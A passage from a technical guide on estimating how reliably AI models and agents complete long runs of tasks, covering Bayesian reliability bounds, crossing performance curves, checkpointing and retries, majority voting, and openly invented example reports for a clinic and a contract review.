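| 100 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.18 | below 0.001 |
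| 300 | 0.055 | 0.065 | 0.006 | below 0.001 |

The predictive curves cross at about 270 tasks. B overtakes A only because so little is known about B. After 20 clean tests, there is still a 10% chance that B's θ is above 0.995, which would give it at least a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. A's ten failures leave only about a 1% chance that its θ is so high. About 80% of B's average R(300) comes from values of θ above 0.995. B's median R(300) is 0.005%, compared with 4% for A.

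B has about a 21% chance of being the better model. This chance is the same for any run length, because the model with the higher θ is better at every n.

Even so, B is the better choice for somebody who believes the prior, will make a single attempt at 300 tasks, and gains nothing unless all of them succeed, because B has the highest chance of success, 6.5%. But with only 20 tests of B, the result depends heavily on the prior. Changing the prior's b parameter from 1 to 2 for both models moves the crossing from about 270 tasks to about 850, and changing it to 0.5 moves the crossing to about 75. Few people could defend one of these values over the others.

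A has the higher lower bound at every length, because each bound is a fixed value of θ (0.983 for A and 0.867 for B) raised to the power n, so the proof applies. The lower bounds suit a company that plans many runs with the same model. Their weakness is that a model with a short record gets a low bound, however good it is. B would need about 175 clean tests in total to overtake A on this criterion, but only 90 to overtake it on predictive reliability at every n.

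More testing is better than choosing by either criterion. B needs 70 more clean tests to reach 90, and according to its predictive curve, it has a 23% chance of passing them all. Both models have less than a 7% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, so for most users the curves cross too late to matter.

### Agents whose risk changes differently during a task

A real change in the models' ranking as n grows requires something that θ^n leaves out. For example, n may measure the length of a single task, and the risk of failure may change differently for different agents as the task goes on.

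Suppose agent C has a 50% horizon of four hours, agent D has a 50% horizon of two hours, and both follow Weibull curves. C's κ is 0.6 and D's is 0.9, the ends of the range Hamilton estimated for leading models.

| Task length | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 96.2% | 98.3% |
| 10 minutes | 90.2% | 92.9% |
| 30 minutes | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 2 hours | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| 8 hours | 35.0% | 8.9% |

D is better on every task shorter than half an hour, although ranking the agents by their 50% horizons would put C first. The choice can also depend on how the same amount of work is divided. D has a 48% chance of completing ten separate 10-minute tasks, compared with 36% for C. On one 100-minute task, C has a 66% chance and D has 56%.

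To find where the curves cross, set (t/T_C)^κ_C equal to (t/T_D)^κ_D, where T_C and T_D are the 50% horizons, and take logarithms:

ln t = (κ_C ln T_C − κ_D ln T_D) / (κ_C − κ_D).

This equation always has exactly one solution if the two values of κ differ. The same is true of METR's log-logistic curves, with β in place of κ. So two fitted curves with different exponents must cross somewhere, even if no agent attempted tasks of that length. The crossing is evidence of a change in ranking only if there are enough results on both sides of it.

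End-of-task results can show that one agent does better on short tasks and the other on long ones. They can't show that this is because the agents' risk changes differently during a task, since falling, constant and rising hazards can all produce the same curve of success rate against task length. Repeated runs of the same task help to distinguish the three hazards. For Ruiqi Zhao's example curve, the chance that two attempts at a task both succeed at the 50% horizon is 33% with a falling hazard, 36% with a constant one and 43% with a rising one.

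Recording the step at which each run fails gives more direct evidence. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for episodes of up to 20 steps, recording when the agent makes its first "claim", which ends the episode. The paper plots Kaplan–Meier curves, which show the share of runs still going after each step, and compares agents by the area under the curve, which is the average number of steps before the claim. Two curves that cross can have the same area, so an assessor needs to see the curves to tell whether they cross.

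The paper also fits a regression for the hazard at each step. In the regression's basic form, one model's odds of the event are the same multiple of the other's at every step. One model therefore has the lower hazard throughout, and the fitted curves can't cross, whatever the data. An assessor can detect a crossing only if the regression allows the difference between models to vary with the step.

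### Models with different strengths

The proof holds if every run draws its tasks independently from the same mix, because then only the average success rate matters. It fails when the tasks in a run are all of one kind.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gives scores by domain for tasks that take a person at least 30 minutes. Kimi K2.5 succeeded on 82.3% of software tasks, 79.3% of web research tasks and 83.8% of document processing tasks. GLM-4.5 Air's scores varied more, at 77.3%, 50.0% and 90.9% respectively. The table is calculated as if these scores were true success rates and each domain made up a third of the work overall. In a single-domain run, every task comes from one domain, chosen at random.

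| n | Kimi K2.5, mixed run | GLM-4.5 Air, mixed run | Kimi K2.5, single-domain run | GLM-4.5 Air, single-domain run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 73% | 82% | 73% |
| 5 | 37% | 20% | 37% | 31% |
| 10 | 13% | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 5.1% |

Kimi K2.5 leads at every length in mixed runs, but GLM-4.5 Air overtakes it at nine tasks in single-domain runs. This happens because long failure-free runs come almost entirely from document processing, where GLM-4.5 Air is stronger. A user who knows the domain in advance can avoid the trade-off by using GLM-4.5 Air for documents and Kimi K2.5 for the rest.

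The ranking of two models can also depend on how many times each must repeat the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the others. Both have an average success rate of 50%. On a randomly chosen problem, the chance of k successes in a row is 0.5^k for the first model and 50% for the second, whatever the value of k. If the first model had a 60% chance on each attempt instead, it would rank higher on one attempt (60% against 50%) but lower on two in a row (36% against 50%).

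To make such differences visible, Dragoi and colleagues plot, for every success rate from 0 to 1, the share of problems that a model solves at least that often. They prove that if one model's share is at least as high as another's at every rate, its pass@k is also at least as high for every k. They prove this by writing pass@k as a weighted average of the shares, with weights that are never negative. The chance that all k attempts succeed, pass^k, is also such an average, with weight kτ^(k−1) at success rate τ, so the result holds for it too. If the two models' share curves cross, their pass^k curves may or may not cross.

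Dragoi and colleagues found a possible case among versions of a small Qwen model trained by different methods. On integration problems, the version trained with GRPO had the highest average success rate, 59.7%, and the version trained with KL-Cov had 58.6%. But the KL-Cov version solved 56.3% of the problems at least four times in five, compared with 48.7% for the GRPO version. The GRPO version is therefore slightly better for a single attempt, though its lead is small enough to be chance, and the KL-Cov version is probably better for a long series of attempts at the same problem.

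Two models can swap ranks on pass@k as k grows without swapping on pass^k, because pass@k requires only one success in k attempts and pass^k requires all k to succeed. Models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers often beat their original versions on one attempt but lose to them on pass@k when k is large. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve, up to 256 attempts, for this reason. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of a Qwen model before and after such training, the trained version's lead had almost vanished on pass@20 but was still visible on pass^20.

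### Agents that repair their mistakes

An agent that repairs its mistakes can have the lower but flatter curve that the legal advice describes. Suppose one agent gets 99% of steps right and never notices a mistake. Another gets 98% right but finds and repairs each mistake ten steps later. The second agent's final result is wrong only if it made a mistake in the last ten steps, so its chance of success stops falling at 0.98^10, or about 82%.

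The first agent is better for jobs of up to 20 steps. At 100 steps, its chance of success is 37%, while the second agent's is still 82%. If the second agent missed one mistake in ten, its chance at 100 steps would be 68%, still well above the first agent's. This comparison assumes that a repaired mistake does no harm. That is reasonable for an unsent draft contract, but a payment to the wrong supplier may be impossible to reverse.

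The layout of the work also affects how far a mistake spreads. In *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026), models went through long lists of records and sorted, added up or looked up the contents of each one. On the longest sorting lists, removing the record numbers cut average accuracy by 64%. Without numbers, the scorer matches the output by position, so skipping one record can make every later record count as wrong, whereas with numbers only the skipped record does. Part of the drop therefore comes from the scoring rule, although a user who needs to match the output to the original records would have the same problem.

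Final scores alone can't show whether an agent recovers from its mistakes. Khanal and colleagues argue that mistakes tend to persist, and cite early failures as evidence. The share of attempts that ended before the agent completed the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. But the same pattern would appear if the first subtask of a long job were harder. A better test is to plant a mistake, such as a wrong ledger entry, at different points in the same job and count how often the agent has corrected it by the end.

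### Deciding whether an observed crossing is real

When two curves cross, an assessor should first check what n counts. If n counts independent tasks from a fixed mix, a crossing between predictive curves reflects uncertainty about θ. Redrawing the curves with lower bounds and with another prior will usually show this, and further tests of the less-tested model will settle which model is better. If n counts steps, task length or repeated attempts, the crossing may be real.

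A fair comparison also requires both models to do the same work under the same conditions at every length. In Khanal and colleagues' trial run, three models on free accounts used up their daily quota after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15%. The choice of tools can reverse the ranking of two models. On the longer tasks, Kimi K2.5 had an average partial-credit score of 0.85 and GLM-4.5 Air 0.76. When the researchers added a note-taking tool, the scores fell to 0.71 and 0.73.

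A real crossing requires one model to be ahead by more than chance at one length and behind by more than chance at another. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score of the ten models on short tasks, 94.9%, but fell to fourth on very long ones, with 66.7%. MiniMax M2.5 scored 93.9% on short tasks and 82.8% on very long ones, and its 16-point lead there exceeds the margin of error of about 12 points. But GLM-4.5 Air's lead on short tasks is 1 point, with a margin of 6, and another table in the same paper puts it last of the top four on short tasks, at 91%. The data show that GLM-4.5 Air declines faster, but not that it was better than MiniMax M2.5 at any length.

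Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were also level on short tasks and 20 points apart on very long ones. By the published margins, none of the 45 pairs of models passes the test on both short and very long tasks. The gaps between models clearly widen as tasks get longer, which is a good reason to test them at the length at which they will be used, but no pair has clearly reversed its ranking.

Comparing the models task by task makes the test more sensitive. The estimated lead is the average, over all M tasks, of one model's success rate minus the other's. Its standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √M. If two models get different results on 8% of short tasks, confirming a lead of 1 percentage point still takes about 3,200 tasks.

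The standard error must also include variation from the choice of test tasks. On 104 booking tasks, Milletarì and Kundu report that training raised the Qwen model's success rate by 9.3 points, with a standard error of 1.1. With twenty attempts per task, run-to-run variation alone would produce an error of about that size. The reported error therefore supports a conclusion about those 104 tasks, but a claim about new tasks would need a wider margin. An assessor who found the crossing by searching many pairs of models should also repeat the comparison on new tasks, because some pairs will swap places by chance.

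Finally, a change in ranking matters only if it appears in the measure the user needs. In Willette and colleagues' tests, Falcon-H1 got 71.9% of records right in the shortest documents and Nemotron 3 Super got 71.1%. In the longest documents, Nemotron got 13.8% right and Falcon-H1 got 3.6%. But neither model got every record right in any of the 240 longest documents, so the change in ranking doesn't help a user who needs a document without errors.

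## Choosing a model and reporting the choice

A user with test results for several models can choose between them in five steps:

1. Decide how many failures the run can survive.
2. Set n to the number of tasks the model will complete before anyone checks the results.
3. Work out the required confidence, c, from what a failed run would cost.
4. Find each model's 95% lower bound for a run of n tasks, and drop any model below c.
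5. Compare the expected costs of the models that remain.

For the third step, suppose that a successful run gains the user an amount V and a failed run loses an amount L. The run is worth making if R(n) × V is greater than (1 − R(n)) × L. Solving for R(n) gives the required confidence:

c = L / (V + L).

If paying 100 invoices automatically saves $100 of a clerk's time, and a run with a wrong payment costs $900 on average to fix, c is 0.9.

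The lower bound is a stricter test than the predictive reliability, and it suits a user who will make many runs with the same model. After a clean test with a uniform prior, the bound reaches c once N + 1 is at least n × ln 0.05 / ln c, which is about 28n for a c of 90% and 58n for 95%. The user with 100 invoices would need 2,843 clean tests, compared with 899 under the predictive rule. This would make no sense for a single batch, since checking 100 payments is much less work than scoring 2,843 tests. Testing is worthwhile when the same results can support many runs. If a model has had few tests, the user should run more before dropping it.

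The cheapest model that passes step four is not always the best choice. Suppose one model charges $0.50 a task and has an R(100) of 97%, and another charges $0.10 and has an R(100) of 92%. Each 100-task run costs $40 more with the first model, but five fewer runs in every 100 fail. The first model is the better choice if a failed run costs more than $800.

### Runs that can survive a few failures

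The number of acceptable failures depends on the work. One wrong payment may ruin a batch of invoices, but a mailing of 100 letters is still useful if two go to the wrong address. If tasks are independent and each succeeds with probability θ, the number of failures in n tasks follows a binomial distribution, and the spreadsheet formula BINOM.DIST(f, n, 1−θ, TRUE) gives the chance of at most f failures. For θ = 0.99 and n = 100, allowing two failures raises the chance of an acceptable run from 37% to 92%.

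This lowers the θ required for a 90% chance of an acceptable run of 100 tasks from about 99.9% to 98.9%, so a model can fail about ten times as often and still be good enough.

Putting the lower bound for θ into the same formula gives a lower bound for the chance of staying within the limit. For model A, with ten failures in 1,000 tests, allowing up to two failures in 100 tasks raises this bound from 18% to 76%.

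Clustering makes failure-free runs more likely but can make it harder to stay within a limit of a few failures. Suppose a model averages three failures in 500 tasks and the user can accept five. If the failures are independent, the run stays within the limit 92% of the time. If they always come in clusters of ten, one cluster is enough to exceed the limit, and the run stays within it only about 74% of the time.

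### Checkpoints and retries

If somebody can detect a failure, the model can try again. Suppose a user needs 200 correct results from a model with θ = 0.99, but finds out only at the end whether any are wrong. Each run of 200 tasks has a 13% chance of having no failures, so getting a failure-free run takes about 7.5 attempts on average, or about 1,500 tasks.

Suppose the user instead checks after every ten tasks and redoes only the blocks that contain a failure. Each block takes 1/0.99^10 ≈ 1.11 attempts on average, so the whole job takes about 221 tasks.

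Checks also cost something. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the average total cost when the user checks every m tasks. If one check costs as much as v tasks, the total is

(n/m) × (m + v) / θ^m.

The table applies it to the 200 tasks, with costs measured in tasks.

| Tasks per block | Free checks | Check costs 1 task | Check costs 5 tasks | Check costs 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
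| 1 | 202 | 404 | 1,212 | 10,303 |
| 10 | 221 | 243 | 332 | 1,327 |
| 20 | 245 | 257 | 306 | 856 |
| 50 | 331 | 337 | 364 | 661 |
| 200 | 1,493 | 1,500 | 1,530 | 1,866 |

The more a check costs, the longer the blocks should be. The last column is plausible. In tests for *Sherlock* (2025), a system that decides where to place checks in a workflow, a single check raised the cost of an output by up to 53.2 times and the time it took by up to 28.9 times. The formula assumes that a check costs the same however long the block is. That may be true when the check compares a batch's total with a bank statement, but a person who reads every result needs five times as long for 50 results as for 10. In that case long blocks save nothing on checking, and short ones are better.

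Checks also reduce the value of a more reliable model. If a failure means redoing the whole run of 200 tasks, a model with θ = 0.999 needs about 244 tasks, compared with 1,493 at θ = 0.99, so it is worth up to six times the price per task. With free checks after every ten tasks, the two models need 202 and 221 tasks, and the more reliable one is worth only 9% more per task.

These figures assume that the check catches every failure. If it misses 10% of the blocks that contain one, the chance that all 200 final results are correct is 81%, about the same as for a model with θ = 0.999 and no checks. If it misses half of the bad blocks, the chance is 36%. Wrong rejections do much less harm. A check that rejects 10% of clean blocks raises the average number of tasks from 221 to 246 but does not affect the final results.

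The formula also holds only if a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, but models fail some tasks every time. If one failure in ten is of this kind, 18% of 200-task jobs contain at least one task that the model will never get right. The user should therefore limit the retries and pass any task that still fails to a person or a different model.

A retry can make things worse when the failed attempt has changed something. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, trying again pays the supplier twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking the outside system before each retry. This made agents more reliable in a simulator with two workflows, but the method treats every operation as either complete or incomplete and needs a good test to tell which.

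Finally, the formula assumes a constant risk of failure. Suppose instead that an agent fails on 5% of the first ten tasks in a session and on 0.5% of later ones. It has 200 tasks to complete, with a check after every ten, and checking adds no work. Starting each block of ten in a fresh session takes about 334 tasks, including repeats, because every block carries the high initial risk. Continuing one session, and restoring it to the last successful check after a failure, takes about 216. Without checks, the chance of completing all 200 tasks without a failure is less than 0.01% with fresh sessions and 23% with one continuous session. The evidence on whether real agents fail less often later in a run is mixed, so a user should try both arrangements on a sample of the work before choosing.

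### A million steps without an error

Retries don't need a separate check if the model's own answers can serve as one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves, so a model that got 99.9% of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes.

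Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a fresh agent. The agent sees the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the position it leads to. MAKER asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

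p^k / (p^k + (1−p)^k).

The chance of a perfect solution is this probability raised to the power of the number of moves. The table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance on the 20-disk puzzle.

| Votes that are right, p | Lead needed, k | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |

The lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so voting remains affordable for very long jobs. Voting also makes price matter more. A model that is right 99.9% of the time is worth only about 36% more per vote than one that is right 99% of the time, since it needs three votes per move instead of about four. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest a simpler rule, choosing the model with the lowest price divided by p, but this ignores the change in k. By that rule, the 99.9% model would be worth only 11% more than the 90% one, but by the table it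 is worth more than three times as much.

To choose a model, the researchers estimated each candidate's error rate on a random sample of moves and projected the cost of solving the whole puzzle. Among the commercial models, GPT-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini the lowest error rate, but GPT-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B would have been even cheaper, but they used GPT-4.1-mini because its online service was more dependable, which matters when a job needs millions of calls.

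With a required lead of three votes, the system solved the puzzle without an error. It settled nearly all the moves within the first few votes, though one took 18 rounds.

Voting fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. For a move on which p is below 50%, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this danger by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because both were often signs of confusion. Roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Discarding the suspect answers hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

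The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The prompt contained a complete strategy, each agent needed only a short description of the position, and every move had one right answer, so a program could compare answers exactly. The moves were also similar enough to predict the error rate from a small sample. A contract summary has none of these advantages. Two good summaries rarely use the same words, so a program can't compare them exactly. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but its mistakes would affect the vote. Much office work falls between these two cases. For example, the total on an invoice has one right answer, so voting could help a model read it as long as the invoice is legible.

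### A report on ten diagnostic queries

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give no test results for their medical and legal examples, so the two reports below use invented models and results to show how a finished report might look.

In the first case, a clinic receives about ten written case summaries overnight, and a doctor reads them in the morning. The clinic wants a model to decide which patients need to come in the same day. One wrong decision could be serious, so the clinic requires a 95% lower bound of at least 95% on the probability of handling ten cases without a failure.

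| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model P, snapshot of 1 November 2026, fixed prompt, no internet access |
| Task | One case summary, with the question "Does this patient need to be seen today?" |
| Failure | An answer that differs from the one two specialists agreed on, or no clear yes or no |
| Operational profile | 50% chest pain, 30% headache, 20% abdominal pain, from last year's records |
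| Test | N = 600, r = 0, with one case from each of 600 patients; 60 cases were urgent |
| Prior | Uniform |
| Predictive reliability | R(1) 99.8%, R(10) 98.4%, R(20) 96.8%, R(50) 92.3% |
| 95% lower bound | R(1) 99.5%, R(10) 95.1%, R(20) 90.5%, R(50) 77.9% |
| Independence checks | Fresh session for each case; no failures, so no count of neighbouring failures; scorers caught all 60 planted wrong answers |
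| Largest n claimed | 10 cases |

The clinic also tested model Q, which costs a tenth as much and failed twice on the same 600 cases. The lower bound on its R(10) is 90.0%, which is below the required level, although its predictive R(10) of 95.2% is above it. The lower bound meets the required level only for runs of up to four cases, so the clinic rejected model Q despite its lower price.

Model P's own margin is narrow. Changing the prior's b from 1 to 2 lowers its bound for ten cases to 92% and shortens the longest run that meets the requirement to six cases. The report should mention this, because a reader who accepts all the test results could still reasonably reject the claim.

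The number of urgent cases in the test matters too, because a model that answered "no" every time would have been right on 540 of the 600. Model P got all 60 urgent cases right, but those 60 tests alone give a lower bound of only 95.2% on the probability that it recognises an urgent case. If urgent cases became more common, the claim of ten would no longer hold. The clinic could improve the evidence by testing more urgent cases and weighting the results by how often such cases occur.

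### A report on 500 contract clauses

In the second case, a company wants to know how much notice it must give to end each of its 500 supplier contracts. Its lawyers will use the list for planning and will reread any contract before ending it, so the company will accept up to five wrong entries. It wants a lower bound of at least 90% on the probability of staying within that limit.

| Item | Entry |
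|---|---|
| Model | Model L, snapshot of 1 November 2026, fixed prompt |
| Task | The termination clause of one contract, from which the model extracts the notice period |
| Failure | A notice period that differs from the one a lawyer found |
| Operational profile | 60% company template, 30% supplier templates, 10% individually negotiated, from the contract register |
| Test | N = 2,000, r = 6, with one clause from each of 2,000 contracts |
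| Prior | Uniform |
| Predictive reliability | R(10) 96.6%, R(100) 71%, R(500) 21% |
| 95% lower bound | R(10) 94.2%, R(100) 55%, R(500) 5% |
| At most five failures in 500 | Predictive probability 98%, lower bound 92% |
| Independence checks | Fresh session for each clause; no neighbouring failures, with 0.015 expected by chance |
| Largest n claimed | 17 clauses with no failures, or 500 with at most five |

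Another model, M, failed only once in 2,000 tests but would cost $100 for the 500 clauses instead of $10. The lower bound on its probability of handling all 500 without a failure is 31%, so neither model can be relied on for a perfect list. Both meet the requirement of at most five failures, so the company chooses the cheaper one. If the company had required a lower bound of 90% on the probability of a perfect list, a model would have needed about 14,200 tests without a failure to qualify.

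The company may find a better arrangement by examining the six failures. Suppose four came from the individually negotiated contracts, which made up only 200 of the tests. The company could give its 50 contracts of this kind to a lawyer and leave the other 450 to the model. Based on the two failures in the remaining 1,800 tests, the predictive chance that the model handles its 450 contracts without a failure is 51%, up from 21% for all 500. Because the company found this split by looking at the failures, it should confirm the improvement on new clauses before relying on it.

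### What the curve leaves out

The curve counts every failure equally, so in the clinic's report, needlessly calling in a healthy patient counts the same as sending home a patient who is having a heart attack. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish reliability from safety, noting that a system may fail often but harmlessly, or rarely but disastrously.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose 12 measures of reliability in four groups. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way each time it does a task, and robustness is whether it copes with rephrased instructions and faulty tools. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the general assistant tasks in GAIA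 and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but the overall reliability score improved only a little.

Safety is not part of that overall score, because Rabanser and colleagues did not want good averages to hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score has a similar weakness, since it multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity. An agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation on 4%. Over 100 tasks, the first agent has a 37% chance of avoiding a high-severity violation, while the second commits none. A user who worries about severe failures should draw a second curve that counts only those failures. In the τ-bench tests, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which would matter to anyone who wants an agent to pay invoices.

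Predictability can be worth as much as a higher θ. Suppose a model with θ = 0.99 flags 5% of its answers as doubtful, and these include 80% of its failures. In a run of 100 tasks, a person would review about five flagged answers. Correcting the wrong ones raises the chance that all 100 results are right from 37% to 82%. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' ratings matched their average success rates better than older models' ratings did. But on GAIA, the ratings had not become better at distinguishing successes from failures, and for some of the newest models they had become worse. A user should therefore measure how many failures the flags catch before relying on them.

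Their consistency measure can't replace the curve either. For a task with success rate s, it is (2s − 1)², so an agent that always fails gets the same perfect score as one that always succeeds. It can still help a user judge whether running the same task again is likely to give a different result. In the robustness tests, many of the models did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, so a test that uses one carefully written prompt may overstate θ for an office where everybody writes their own.

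How much of this a report should include depends on who sees the results before they take effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### Revising the report for a new model version

A report applies to one version of a model with one prompt and one set of tools. After an update, the old results count only as far as the assessor can argue that the new version is no worse, and any failure in the new version's test stays in the record.

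Littlewood and colleagues worked out how much the old results contribute in the worst case. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails on at most 1 task in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new version, its expected failure probability could be as high as 11%. Ten clean tests lower this worst case to 0.51%, and 1,000 lower it to 0.104%. More clean tests cannot lower it below 0.1%, because the assessor's beliefs allow for the new version failing on exactly 1 task in 1,000.

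Raising the average θ to the power n never overstates R(n), so these single-task figures also give a lower limit for longer runs. After ten clean tests, R(10) is at least 0.9949^10, or 95%. A uniform prior that ignored the old version would give 52%. After 1,000 clean tests, the same method puts R(100) at 90% or more, and the uniform prior gives 91%. The old record therefore helps most in the first days after a release, when the new version has few results.

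That benefit depends on the assessor being 90% sure that the new version is no worse. If the assessor is 50% sure, the limit for R(10) after ten clean tests drops from 95% to 75%. For bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. But a new language model can improve on average while getting worse at the kind of task a user cares about.

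For the clinic, 600 tests of model P without a failure give 95% confidence that it fails on no more than about 0.5% of cases. If the clinic is 90% sure that the new version is no worse, and the new version passes 100 new tests, its predictive R(10) is at least 94%. That is reassuring, but the clinic's requirement was for a lower bound, so it should run the full test again. This takes much less work the second time, because the specialists have already agreed on the answers. But if the clinic adjusts its prompt until the new version passes those 600 cases, they are no longer a fair sample, and it will need new ones.

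The use may change instead of the model, for instance if the company starts extracting notice periods from leases. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies a similar method to self-driving cars that move to a new environment. In its example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old environment counted for about as much as 120 in the new one. That ratio depends on the beliefs chosen for the example, but it shows that old evidence can count for much less even when the new conditions are thought to be easier.

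A user who can't wait for a full test can introduce the new version in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this approach for self-driving cars, where each period of safe driving justifies a longer one. With a uniform prior and a required predictive reliability of 90%, a user can allow a run about a ninth as long as the clean record so far. If somebody checks that run and finds no failures, the record and the permitted length of the next run both grow by about a ninth. The permitted length doubles after about seven such runs, but a single failure cuts it roughly in half.
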